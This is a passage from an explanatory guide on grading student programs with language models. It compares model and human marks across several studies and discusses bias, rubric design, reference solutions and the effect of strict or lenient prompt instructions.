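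A grader can mark harshly on average and still over-mark the weakest students. On 114 students from the computer vision exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 19.8 out of 35, compared with a human average of 25.3, a bias of −5.5. But the model's marks had a standard deviation of only 2.1, against 8.0 for the human marks, so almost everyone got about 20. Even if the model had ranked the students perfectly, the slope would be 2.1/8.0, or about 0.26, and the crossover, below which the model over-marks, would be near 18. A student whom the human graders gave 9 would get between 15 and 16, and a student with full marks would get 22. Errors in the ranking would make the line even flatter.

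Even much more accurate graders need the same check. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the most accurate model on that exam, had an average bias of +0.01. Habibullah and colleagues found that its remaining errors were concentrated among students who scored below 15 out of 35, a group on which the human graders also disagreed more. We can't tell from the average bias whether the model marked those students too high or too low.

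Abualkishik and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with lecturers on 534 assignments. They conclude that it was slightly stricter than the lecturers, particularly on weaker work. Their own figures point the other way. The lower quartile is the mark that a quarter of the class falls below, and the upper quartile is the mark that a quarter of the class exceeds:

| Language | Lower quartile, GPT-4o | Lower quartile, lecturers | Upper quartile, GPT-4o | Upper quartile, lecturers |
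|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 65 | 67 | 88 | 92 |
| C++ | 60 | 65 | 79 | 85 |
| Java | 59 | 61 | 77 | 82 |

In all three languages the gap is wider at the top. The lowest mark in the Python class was 21 from GPT-4o and 16 from the lecturers. This looks like mild squeezing, but the evidence is indirect because GPT-4o's quartiles and the lecturers' may not correspond to the same students. Plotting the gap for each mark band would settle the question. In a review of earlier work, Jukiewicz cites clearer evidence from Mahdaoui and colleagues (2025), who combined language models with older machine-learning methods and found that the combined system still tended to overestimate low grades and underestimate high ones.

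Such a plot can be misleading for two reasons. A student with a human mark of 0 can't get less than 0 from the model, so any mistake in that band is an over-mark. The average gap is also noisy in bands with few programs. If the gaps within a band have a standard deviation of 2 marks, the average over 20 programs is uncertain by about 0.9 marks in either direction.

Opposite errors can cancel between questions as well as between students, so the teacher should make a separate plot for each question. On the computer vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite was 2.12 marks too harsh on a question about building an image classifier and 0.63 marks too generous on one about labelling regions of an image. The total showed only the net bias of −1.78.

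### Generous on one exam and harsh on another

The largest body of evidence on over-marking comes from the two exams that Habibullah and colleagues studied. They used the same neutral instruction on both. On the machine learning exam, 15 of the 17 open-weights models marked too generously, by between 1.51 and 14.89 marks out of about 65. On the computer vision exam, 13 of the same 17 marked too harshly, and the most generous was only 1.68 marks out of 35 too high. These are some of the biases, with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison:

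| Model | Computer vision exam (out of 35) | Machine learning exam (out of about 65) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | −3.44 | +14.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.19 | +10.31 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +0.51 | +9.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −7.35 | −0.21 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | +5.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +0.01 | +2.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.65 | +1.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −3.24 | −2.64 |

A department that tested Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba, on the computer vision exam would have found almost no bias. The same model gave students an average of nine and a half marks too many on the machine learning exam.

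All 24 models in the study, including the seven commercial ones, shifted towards more generous marks relative to the human graders on the machine learning exam. Something about the exam or its graders must have caused this, since 24 models from eight companies are unlikely to have all shifted the same way by chance.

The standard of the work may be one cause. The human graders' average was 26.0 out of 35 (74%) on the computer vision exam and 29.6 out of about 65 (46%) on the machine learning exam, although the second total includes some bonus marks. If models squeeze marks towards a fairly good score, they will over-mark a class with many weak submissions and under-mark a class with many strong ones. Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern. It averaged 40.5 on a sample from the machine learning exam where the human average was 30.9. The other possibility is that the human graders on the machine learning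 exam were harsher than its rubric required. Plotting the gap by band for both exams would help to distinguish these explanations. If squeezing were the whole explanation, students with the same percentage from the human graders would show about the same bias on either exam.

The computer vision prompt included a document of grading guidelines, but the machine learning exam had none. This difference probably matters little, because removing the guidelines on the computer vision exam only moved Gemini Flash-Lite's bias from −1.78 to −1.42.

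### Studies in which models mark lower than teachers

Jukiewicz, by contrast, found that all 18 models tested gave lower marks on average than teachers did on short Python tasks. The answers came from four years of an introductory course for cognitive science students, and each could earn 0, 0.5 or 1. The teachers' average was 0.726, while the models' averages ranged from 0.290 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.608 for Claude Haiku 3.5.

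The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers and, judging by their average, 0 to about 18%. GPT-5 gave full marks to 30% and 0 to 48%. Either the teachers passed many faulty programs or GPT-5 failed many acceptable ones. Claude Haiku 3.5, the most generous model, agreed best with the teachers, ahead of newer and larger models from the same company. A model can therefore rank first in such a comparison partly because it is lenient. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier.

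Qiu and colleagues also found a wide gap. On first-year engineering assignments, their system gave an average of 59.95 out of 100 and the tutors gave 80.53. These averages cover different sets of work, 79 submissions for the system and 184 for the tutors. But the regression line the researchers fitted to the 79 submissions with both marks implies that the tutors gave those an average of about 79 out of 100, around 19 marks more than the system did.

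The two sets of marks had a correlation of −0.177, which is not distinguishable from zero, so this should not be called strictness. A strict grader that understood the work would still put better programs above worse ones. Qiu and colleagues infer that the tutors and the system broadly agree on which work is better because both sets of marks bunch towards the upper end, but two graders can produce the same shape of distribution while ranking the students in completely different orders.

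At least part of the problem may lie in the software around the model. The system flagged 41 of 120 submissions for manual review and gave them provisional zeros, which the researchers left out of the averages. In one of their examples, the tutor praised the student's documentation and said that the work addressed every part of the rubric. For the same submission, the model commented that it could not complete the evaluation because the code and written text were missing. A low mark from such a system may mean only that a file failed to load. The reference solution in the test set would help catch this if the teacher submits it in the same format and by the same route as a student would.

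The gap was much smaller for Abualkishik and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and the lecturers the same detailed rubric. GPT-4o's average marks were lower than the lecturers' by 2.0 out of 100 in Python, 5.3 in C++ and 4.0 in Java.

### Why the direction changes

Generous teachers could account for some of these gaps. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's overall bias was almost zero, but when measured separately against each of the ten pairs of human graders on the computer vision exam, it ranged from −0.91 to +1.63 marks out of 35. The pairs had broadly comparable groups of students, so this variation probably came from how harshly or generously each pair marked.

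Those graders also give a rough idea of how large such an effect can be. Within a pair, one grader gave the same papers up to 3.11 more marks on average than the other, or 9% of the total. The gaps between GPT-4o and the lecturers are smaller than that, at 2 to 5 marks out of 100, so a different lecturer might have erased or reversed them. Jukiewicz found larger gaps, of 12 to 44 percentage points. Teachers' generosity could still explain part of them, and Jukiewicz suggests tiredness and leniency as possible causes. Running the students' programs would help show how much of the gap generosity explains.

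The choice of model also affects bias, but a model that is harsh in one study may be lenient in another. On the machine learning exam, models given the same prompt and students differed in bias by more than 16 marks. Jukiewicz's review cites one study that classes Gemini 2.0 as a harsh grader, and cites Cisneros-González and colleagues for finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash can be lenient. A model's size doesn't reliably predict its bias either. Qwen3-Coder-480B was far more generous on the machine learning exam than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has a fifteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

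The wording and contents of the prompt can raise or lower marks. A lenient instruction can raise them sharply, and so can leaving out the reference solution. In Jukiewicz's study, the prompt may have made the models look harsher than necessary. The course had written descriptions of its three grades. "Almost correct" covered programs that work in some cases and fail in others, while "incorrect" was for serious errors that stop a program from working. The prompt gave the models only the three labels, and they used the middle one very differently. GPT-4o mini chose "almost correct" for 51% of the answers and GPT-4.1 nano for 4%. Marking the same answers again with the descriptions in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from leaving them out.

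## Choosing the rubric and the reference solution

Changing the rubric or the reference solution can raise or lower the marks of a whole class. The teacher has to decide how closely each should describe the expected program. Too little detail leaves the criteria for marks up to the model, while too much may lead it to deduct marks from students who solved the task another way.

### General rubrics and rubrics for one question

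A general rubric has the same criteria for every task, such as "correctness, 30 marks". A question-specific rubric lists what one task requires. The cricket example in the first section comes from a question-specific rubric that Pathak and colleagues used, with one mark for each of nine steps:

1. make an empty list for the players
2. open the specified file
3. skip the header row
4. read the file line by line to the end
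5. split each line into its fields
6. make a player from the fields
7. add the player to the list
8. close the file
9. return the list

The student got step 1 wrong, and the human graders accepted the other eight, so the mark was 8 out of 9. If the rubric were only "correctness, 30 marks", a grader could defend almost any mark for this program. It does not compile, which might justify 0, but a few small corrections would make it work, which might justify 27. Each grader would have to invent the missing scheme, and a model might apply a different one to each student.

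Even nine precise steps leave some room for judgement. The method takes the file name as an input, but the student ignored it and hard-coded a particular one. The human graders still gave the mark for step 2. A model that took "the specified file" literally would withhold that mark and give a total of 7.

Pathak and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric on two sets of Java programs. The first was from a university exam in autumn 2024, in which students completed seven methods for reading, filtering and updating data, for 35 marks. They sampled 80 of the 350 scripts, drawing 20 at random from each of four mark bands (0–10, 10–20, 20–30 and 30–35). The second set had 150 programs from the practice website Geeks for Geeks, six for each of 25 algorithm problems. Of each six, three were correct, one gave wrong answers, one was too slow and one did not compile. Two final-year students agreed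 on a mark for every program, using question-specific rubrics in which each step earned all of its marks or none.

The researchers tried several ways of marking these programs. CodeBERTScore, an older technique that uses no large language model, measures how similar a program is to the reference solution. CodeJudge asks a model whether the code is right or wrong, without a rubric. With general rubrics, the researchers tested both the five-part scheme by Phung and colleagues, described in the first section, and a vote among several models. They repeated the vote with question-specific rubrics. On the Java exam, they also tested a single model, giving it either the whole question-specific rubric or one criterion at a time.

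Besides correlation, they measured what they call leniency:

leniency = average of (model's mark / marks available − human mark / marks available)

This is the bias as a share of the marks available, so it runs from −1 to 1. A grader scores 1 if it gives full marks to students who all deserved 0, and −1 if it gives 0 to students who all deserved full marks. Pathak and colleagues suggest aiming for between −0.1 and 0.1. That target is loose, because on the 35-mark computer vision exam in the earlier sections it would allow a bias of up to 3.5 marks, while two human graders differed by an average of only 2.61 marks.

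| Method | Rubric | Correlation, Java exam | Leniency, Java exam | Correlation, algorithms | Leniency, algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | none | 0.354 | – | 0.126 | – |
| CodeJudge | none | 0.717 | −0.233 | 0.423 | −0.315 |
| Five-part scheme | general | 0.844 | −0.121 | 0.470 | −0.054 |
| Vote among models | general | 0.904 | −0.071 | 0.562 | −0.098 |
| Vote among models | question-specific | 0.900 | −0.067 | 0.825 | +0.005 |
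| Whole rubric at once, OpenAI model | question-specific | 0.912 | +0.082 | – | – |
| Whole rubric at once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | question-specific | 0.840 | −0.008 | – | – |
| One criterion per call | question-specific | 0.742 | −0.329 | – | – |

On the algorithm problems, the question-specific rubrics raised the vote's correlation with the human marks from 0.562 to 0.825. On the Java exam they made almost no difference. Pathak and colleagues think this is because the voting prompt also contained a reference solution. Students who fill in a template step by step tend to write something close to the teacher's program, so the reference solution can provide much of the same guidance as a rubric. It may help less on an algorithm problem, which can have several very different correct solutions.

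The scoring may also have contributed to the tie. When the researchers used voting with the general rubric on the Java exam, they still had each of the seven methods marked separately, and they weighted each method by its marks in the exam's own scheme. The "general" version therefore already included much of the question-specific one.

The rubrics alone may not explain the gain on the algorithm problems, because the question-specific version also had GPT-4o identify, before marking, which of the rubric's solutions the student had attempted. The researchers also used older models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are much better at recognising a correct algorithm without help, so a general rubric would probably do less harm now. But however good a model is at programming, it still needs to be told how a particular teacher divides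 the marks for a partly correct program.

### Writing criteria that accept more than one solution

One of the algorithm problems asks whether two words are anagrams. Its rubric describes three solutions, each worth four marks. A student can keep one table of letter counts, adding for the first word and subtracting for the second, or keep a separate table for each word and compare them. A student can also sort the letters of both words, for two marks, and check that the results match, for another two.

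Listing three solutions in the rubric is much fairer than listing only one, but a student may find a fourth. For example, a program could cross each letter of the first word off the second and check that nothing is left over. The prompt required the model to choose one of the listed solutions by its exact name and forbade it to add criteria, so it would have to grade the fourth solution by criteria written for a different one. A final line in the rubric, such as "any other correct method: full marks, with part marks for comparable progress", would let the model grade it as a separate solution.

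Criteria that name an action have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Step 8 of the cricket rubric gives a mark for closing the file. One form of Java's `try` statement closes a file automatically, so a student who uses it doesn't write a command to close the file. A grader that searches for the command will refuse the mark, although the student has used the safer technique. The criterion "The file is closed when reading ends" would cover both techniques. The `average` rubric in the first section also describes results ("returns 0 for an empty list"), so it does not matter whether the student uses a loop. If the exercise is meant to teach loops, the rubric should have a separate line for that.

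A more detailed rubric does not always help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which more complex rubrics reduced agreement between models and people, and evidence that having a model expand the criteria can also reduce it. Fewer levels within each criterion may help. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test for AI systems that write research reports, found that agreement between models and people rose by about 20 percentage points when "met" or "not met" replaced three levels per criterion. Part of that rise is automatic, because two graders are more likely to agree when they have fewer options. A two-level criterion also gives no credit for partial success, so a teacher who wants to reward it needs to split the criterion into smaller ones, as the cricket rubric does.

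Marked examples can show a model the marking conventions that a rubric leaves out. Habibullah and colleagues added two worked examples per question to the prompt for Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weights model. Its mean absolute error fell from 4.50 to 3.34 marks out of 35 on the computer vision exam, and from 11.12 to 5.84 out of about 65 on the machine learning exam, where its bias also fell from +10.44 to +4.56. The marks in those examples came from the most accurate Gemini models, not from people. For Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, the error fell by only 0.31 marks on the first exam. On the second, the examples made its prompts so long that the calls for hundreds of students failed.

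### The whole rubric at once or one criterion per call

A teacher can send the model the whole rubric at once or make a separate call for each criterion. In the experiment by Pathak and colleagues, this choice affected the leniency of the marks much more than the kind of rubric did. On the Java exam, the OpenAI model gave about 2.9 marks too many out of 35 (a leniency of +0.082) when it received the whole rubric, and about 11.5 marks too few (−0.329) when it received one criterion per call.

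The researchers drew equal numbers of scripts from the four mark bands, so if the marks in each band averaged the middle of the band, the human average for the 80 scripts was about 19 out of 35. The single-criterion grader would then have averaged about 8, less than half the human average. Its correlation with the human marks was also lower, at 0.742 against 0.912, so adding 11.5 to every mark would not have corrected all its errors.

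The single-criterion prompt told the model to "be liberal with the quality of the code and the marking", so the prompt's tone can't explain the harshness. Pathak and colleagues suggest that a model given only one requirement examines it very closely and answers no unless the code meets it completely. In the cricket program, a model asked only about step 2 may focus on the file name that the student typed in. A model that also sees the other eight steps can infer that the exercise is about reading a file of players and that the file name is minor.

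A student can also lose marks more than once for the same fault when each step is graded in a separate call. The student's faulty line in step 1 means that, strictly speaking, no list exists. The model could then deduct a mark at step 7 because the program can't add a player to a list it never created, and another at step 9 because there is no list to return. Each deduction is defensible by itself, but the student loses three marks for one mistake. A human grader deducts the mark at step 1 and then reads on as if the line were correct. A model can do the same only if the prompt for each later step includes information about step 1.

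Hajizada and colleagues designed their notebook grader to avoid this problem by sending questions that depend on each other in one call, usually two to four at a time. In their example, a student chooses a piece of data to leave out of a model of house prices, retrains the model, and then discusses the change. If the student makes a mistake in the first part and carries it consistently through the others, the grader can count it only once. It can also detect when a student justifies leaving out the number of bedrooms but then leaves out the floor area, which it couldn't do if it graded each question in a separate call.

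Some of the difference between the two graders may come from the form of their answers rather than from the use of separate calls. The single-criterion grader had to answer yes or no, while the whole-rubric grader returned a number for each line and so could have given one mark for a two-mark step.

Grading each criterion in a separate call should also prevent the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality affects the marks for others. For example, a tidy program may get the benefit of the doubt on correctness. In the study of essays and instruction following that *Agreement Without Alignment* cites, separate calls tended to bring models closer to people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested separate and combined calls on chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies with three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8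 Flash. The main findings were the same either way, and the models agreed with one another more than with people wherever the criteria had several levels.

None of that work involved code, where one line often depends on another. If a program never creates a list, every line that uses the list is affected, whereas a weak introduction to an essay doesn't make its grammar wrong. The large penalty for separate calls may therefore be specific to step-by-step rubrics for programs, or to models as old as GPT-4o mini. Separate calls also don't reliably protect a grader from a harsh instruction in the prompt.

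Cost matters less. Every step in the Java exam was worth one or two marks, so marking each separately takes between 18 and 35 calls per student. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises much less than the number of calls. A teacher can sensibly start by sending the whole rubric in one call and requiring a mark and a comment for each criterion. If the teacher wants separate calls, perhaps because the model keeps skipping criteria, each prompt can include the full rubric, with an instruction to judge only one line and assume that earlier steps work.

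### Marking without a reference solution

Because a modern model can usually solve a first-year exercise by itself, a teacher may leave out the reference solution. Lin, who ran the empty answer sheet experiment in the previous section, tested what the official answer contributes. For twelve of the school exam questions, Lin first removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer wherever one existed, then removed the official answer too. The same six model configurations marked the same answers each time.

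Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the models marking them. A value of 1 would mean the models were interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full prompt and 0.888 without the criteria, which is not a measurable change, and marks rose by only 0.016 of full marks. When Lin removed the official answers as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 0.074 of full marks, or 2.6 marks on a 35-mark exam.

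Without the official answer, how well a model grades a question depends partly on whether it can answer the question itself. On a mathematics question and a civics question that the models could work out for themselves, they still separated good answers from weaker ones as well as before. On questions that a grader could only check against the official answer, the spread in marks between answers shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Reasoning effort, which had made almost no difference before, also began to matter. GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from those the models had agreed on with the full rubric by an average of 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

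Programming exercises are often more like the mathematics question, because a capable model can work out a correct program. But the finding about criteria probably applies less well to programming. Many of Lin's questions had short answers with a definite key, so the key implied most of the criteria. A reference program shows what earns full marks, but not how many marks to give for a single step, such as opening the file. The comparison of spread also rests on only five of Lin's questions, because the others didn't separate the answers enough.

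Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution on the two programming exams for five models, leaving the rubric in place. Gemini 3 Flash Preview marked only the first 100 students in this comparison, both with and without the reference:

| Exam and model | Bias with reference | Bias without | MAE with reference | MAE without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer vision (out of 35)** | | | | |
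| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | +3.30 | 3.34 | 4.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.18 | +0.71 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −7.35 | −1.56 | 7.49 | 3.12 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.70 | +1.29 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −4.84 | +2.16 | 5.68 | 4.29 |
| **Machine learning (out of about 65)** | | | | |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +5.98 | +12.16 | 7.53 | 12.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +3.04 | +3.51 | 3.87 | 4.35 |
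| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.21 | +1.20 | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +10.44 | +11.53 | 11.12 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +3.77 | +5.57 | 6.88 | 7.51 |

Removing the reference solution raised marks in all ten comparisons. Comparing the student's program with a reference helps the model detect missing pieces that it would otherwise overlook. On the machine learning exam, where most of these models already gave marks that were too high, removing the reference made all five less accurate. On the computer vision exam, the three Qwen models had given marks that were too low, so the increase brought them closer to the human marks.

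The rise differed greatly between models. Marks from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the strongest of the five, changed by less than one on either exam, while marks from Gemini Flash-Lite rose by 5.08 on one and 6.18 on the other. This fits Lin's finding that capability matters more when the reference solution is missing. A teacher with a strong model and a short exercise may lose little by omitting the reference solution, but a teacher with a weaker model could inflate students' totals by several marks without noticing.

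If no reference solution exists, the teacher can generate one with a model, run it against some tests, read it through, and have every student's work graded against it. This is safer than having the model solve the task afresh for each student, since it might then grade two students against different solutions, one of which could be wrong.

### Correct programs that differ from the reference

A reference solution can also make a grader too harsh, because the grader may penalise valid differences from it. Habibullah and colleagues noticed this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the harshest of the 17 open-weights models on the computer vision exam. Its explanations often criticised students for using different variable names from the reference solution, or for putting the layers of a neural network in a different but valid order. Without the reference solution, the model's MAE fell from 7.49 to 3.12.

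The fall in error is weaker evidence of this problem than it looks, because removing the reference raised every model's marks, and any increase would help a model that was marking 7.35 too low. On the machine learning exam, where the same model had almost no bias, removing the reference made its marking very slightly less accurate. The model's explanations are stronger evidence, since they show it deducting marks for things that do not matter. But Habibullah and colleagues did not count how often correct, unconventional programs lost marks, so the evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

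Hajizada and colleagues give the grader a rubric and the student's work but, by default, not the reference solution. A model writes the rubric from the reference solution once per assignment. A second call then "softens" the rubric by rewriting any criterion that demands the teacher's particular choice. For example, a criterion that names one tool for rescaling data becomes one that accepts any equivalent method, and a criterion that requires a particular error value becomes one that accepts any value consistent with the student's own results. Staff read and edit the softened rubric before marking begins.

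This design suits data analysis, where students make different reasonable choices and get different correct numbers. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics, which start from full marks and list deductions, work best for faults that someone can name in advance, and less well for open-ended questions, where an answer can be weak in many ways. Habibullah and colleagues found that models graded more generously without the reference solution, so a softened rubric may have the same effect if it omits anything the grader needs from that solution. The close agreement with instructors described in the second section was measured for the whole system, so it does not show what softening contributes.

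Where the exercise has essentially one good solution, the simpler approach is to keep the reference solution and tell the model that it is only one example of a correct program. The teacher can check whether this works with one more file in the test set from the previous section. If the reference solution for `average` adds up the marks in a loop, the extra file could be:

```python
def average(marks):
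    return sum(marks) / len(marks) if marks else 0
```

This program has no loop or running total, and it deserves 10 out of 10. If the grader gives full marks to the reference solution but not to this program, it is rewarding similarity to the reference. For larger tasks, good programs to test the grader with include correct ones from earlier years that surprised the people marking them. A human can run the tests to confirm that each program works, then check which criteria the grader deducted marks for.

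### Repairing the program and deducting marks

The model can also correct the student's own program and base the mark on how much it had to change. This avoids comparing every student with the same reference solution. Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, call this reverse grading. The model explains each change, classifies it as minor or major, and subtracts marks from 10 accordingly. They propose the method for programs that fail their unit tests, where a teacher wants to give partial credit.

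The cricket program shows the appeal of this approach. A model would replace the faulty line that creates the list, describe this as a minor repair, and take off one mark, as the human graders did. The mark would not depend on how closely the rest of the program resembled the teacher's. The student would also get a working version of their own code, which may be more useful than a list of unmet criteria.

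Memon and Mohamed compared this method with direct marking, in which the model applies the rubric to the program as it stands. The rubric covered syntax, logic, output and style. GPT-4 did the marking, and teaching assistants marked the same programs. The programs were short Java exercises that another model, Gemini Flash 2.0, had written to imitate poor, moderate and good student work. The researchers tried both methods on a 10-point scale and on a 100-point scale, which they converted back to 10. These were the average marks:

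| Marked by | Poor programs | Moderate programs | Good programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10-point scale | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Direct, 100-point scale | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| Repair, 10-point scale | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
| Repair, 100-point scale | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

The repair method gave higher marks than the teaching assistants in every group, and its marks were further from theirs than those from direct marking. It did worst on poor programs, giving them nearly twice the teaching assistants' mark on the 10-point scale and two and a half times their mark on the 100-point scale. Memon and Mohamed write that the repair method matches the teaching assistants more closely on moderate and good programs, and that with the 100-point scale it often came within half a mark of them. Their averages do not support the half-mark claim, since the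 smallest gap for the repair method on that scale is 1.22 marks. Using the 100-point scale instead of the 10-point scale raised the average mark in all six comparisons, but brought it closer to the teaching assistants' average only for direct marking of good programs.

Two features of the method could explain the generosity. Every program starts with full marks and loses them only when the model finds something to repair, so each fault that the model misses leaves the student's mark too high. The size of a repair is also a poor guide to how serious the fault is. In the plausible but wrong version of `average` from the previous section, a model could easily call the change from `total = m` to `total = total + m` minor. But without that change the program gives the wrong mean for almost every list, and the rubric takes off five marks for that. A model could also repair an empty file by writing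 the whole program and then list this as a single change.

This is a small test of an old model on artificial programs, and the averages do not show how far off individual marks were. A newer model would miss fewer faults, but it would still need a better rule for deductions. A teacher could require the model to assign each repair to a line of the rubric and deduct what that line is worth. The wrong version of `average` would then lose five marks, and a program that fails only on an empty list would lose three. The teacher can also run the repaired program. If it still fails the tests, the model has missed at least one fault, and the mark is probably too high.

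## Telling the grader how strict to be

A teacher who finds a grader too generous will probably first add a sentence to the prompt, such as "mark strictly". Habibullah and colleagues tested several such instructions on the two exams from the second section. Some models handled them, but others gave every student zero.

The harsh version replaced the neutral prompt's opening about a "strict but fair" assistant with three sentences. These described the model as a harsh teaching assistant, instructed it to give the lowest score it could defend to any task that was incomplete, faulty or inconsistent with the rubric, and prohibited partial credit for any task that did not run correctly. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

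### Graders that stopped grading

On the computer vision exam, the researchers considered a grader unusable if its mean absolute error was at least 8 marks out of 35, about three times the disagreement between human graders. All 17 open-weights models were usable with the neutral prompt, but 14 became unusable with the harsh one.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave all or nearly all students zero, and their averages were 0.00. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.56, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave 88% of the class zero for the whole exam. The human graders' average was 26.0, so most of these students had written programs that largely worked. These failures could not have been predicted from the neutral results, in which Mistral-Small-24B was the fifth most accurate of the 17 models, with an error of 3.66.

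Other models kept grading but marked everyone down. Gemma-3-27B gave nobody zero on the first question, yet its totals were 11.5 marks too low on average. A third group gave many students zero on one question and ordinary marks on the next. The explanation beside a zero sometimes listed marks the student had earned. The error alone does not distinguish these cases. GLM-4-32B had a smaller error than Gemma-3-27B (9.66 against 11.55), although it gave 273 of the 570 students zero on the first question. Counting the zeros on each question is a quick way to spot a model that gives too many.

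Bigger models were not reliably safer. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an error of 21.02, while the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B just stayed in the range at 7.92. The other two models that stayed in the range were Qwen3-Coder-480B (3.78) and Qwen3-235B (7.32). These are the two largest models in the study, but both are from the Qwen family, so their better results could come from their size or from how Alibaba trains its models.

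### Separating tone from policy

The harsh instruction combines a tone with two policies about when to withhold marks. To find out which raised the error, the researchers kept both policies word for word and changed only the adjective, calling the assistant strict, rigorous or fair. Across five models, the choice of adjective changed the error by between 0.94 and 2.15 marks, in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25.05 when the prompt called it a fair assistant. The researchers also added the word "harsh" to the neutral sentence without the policies, which raised the error by less than one mark in all five models.

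They then added the policies one at a time for three models. These are the errors out of 35:

| Model | Neutral | Harsh tone only | Tone + lowest defensible score | Tone + no partial credit | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

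An error of 26.04 means that the model gave every student zero. Banning partial credit was enough to cause this in two of the models, while the instruction to give the lowest defensible score had more effect on the Qwen model. On the machine learning exam, each model did worst under the same policy as before.

The ban on partial credit is a bad instruction even for a grader that follows it sensibly. The `average` program in the first section, which crashes on an empty list, earns 7 out of 10 under its rubric. If a crash on one input means the program does not "run correctly", the ban makes the mark 0, and the prompt then requires two different marks for the same work. The model also has to guess whether a program runs, because these graders read the code without running it.

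Habibullah and colleagues removed the itemised list of marks from the harsh prompt, leaving only the rubric table. On the computer vision exam, the error rose in all five models they tried, by as much as 6.42 marks. On the machine learning exam, it rose clearly in two of the five and hardly changed in the others. If the models had broken down because the policy and the rubric conflict, weakening the rubric's side should have reduced the error. The itemised marks may remind a model that part marks exist, but the researchers leave the cause open. The results are still a reason not to shorten the rubric in the hope of making a strict prompt clearer.

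Asking for precision is much safer than telling the model to withhold credit. Two other instructions, "rigorous" and "exacting", asked the models to apply the rubric precisely and contained neither policy. Of the 13 open-weights models given every version, two left the usable range under "rigorous" and two under "exacting", compared with 11 under the harsh instruction.

If the real disagreement is about partial credit, the prompt can state the rule. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) does this with a "liberal" policy that gives credit for valid mathematical ideas even when the notation or wording is imperfect. For programs, a teacher could write, "If one error stops the program from running, deduct the marks for the criterion it breaks, and judge the rest as if that line were correct." The human graders marked the cricket program in the first section this way.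 Habibullah and colleagues did not test such an instruction, so the teacher should try it on marked work, as with any other change to the prompt. A department that does want to give nothing for programs that don't run should use a compiler or a test to identify them.

### Commercial models under three instructions

None of the commercial models gave everyone zero. The table shows how far the harsh and lenient instructions moved their marks. Claude Opus 5 had no lenient run, and its harsh run covered only the first exam.

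| Model and instruction | Computer vision: MAE | Bias | Machine learning: MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | | | | |
| neutral | 2.43 | −1.65 | 3.54 | +1.23 |
| harsh | 4.43 | −4.25 | 3.70 | −1.38 |
| lenient | 2.25 | +1.13 | 6.29 | +5.83 |
| **GPT-5.4** | | | | |
| neutral | 4.69 | −4.45 | 4.30 | −1.95 |
| harsh | 6.90 | −6.81 | 5.11 | −3.61 |
| lenient | 2.69 | +1.00 | 8.30 | +7.94 |
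| **Claude Opus 5** | | | | |
| neutral | 3.54 | −3.24 | 4.37 | −2.64 |
| harsh | 5.17 | −5.02 | – | – |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | | | | |
| neutral | 1.86 | −0.82 | 3.40 | +1.18 |
| harsh | 2.75 | −2.09 | 3.67 | −1.00 |
| lenient | 1.79 | +0.82 | 4.48 | +3.46 |
| **Gemini Flash-Lite** | | | | |
| neutral | 3.34 | −1.78 | 7.53 | +5.98 |
| harsh | 5.75 | −5.44 | 9.02 | −7.83 |
| lenient | 4.49 | +4.01 | 17.86 | +17.80 |

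The instructions always moved the bias in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. The harsh instruction lowered Gemini Flash-Lite's marks by 3.7 on the first exam and by 13.8 on the second. Relative to each exam's total, the effect was about twice as large on the second, so a teacher who measured it on one exam could not have predicted its size on the other.

The lenient instruction did the most harm. It made Gemini Flash-Lite over-mark the machine learning exam by 17.80 marks out of about 65, which would have raised the class average from the human graders' 30 or so to about 47. This was the only commercial run outside the usable range, which ends at an error of 15.7 on that exam. The instructions could change open-weights models' marks even more. Llama-3.1-8B gave everyone zero under the harsh instruction and over-marked by 27.69 under the lenient one, which would have raised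 the class average to about 57.

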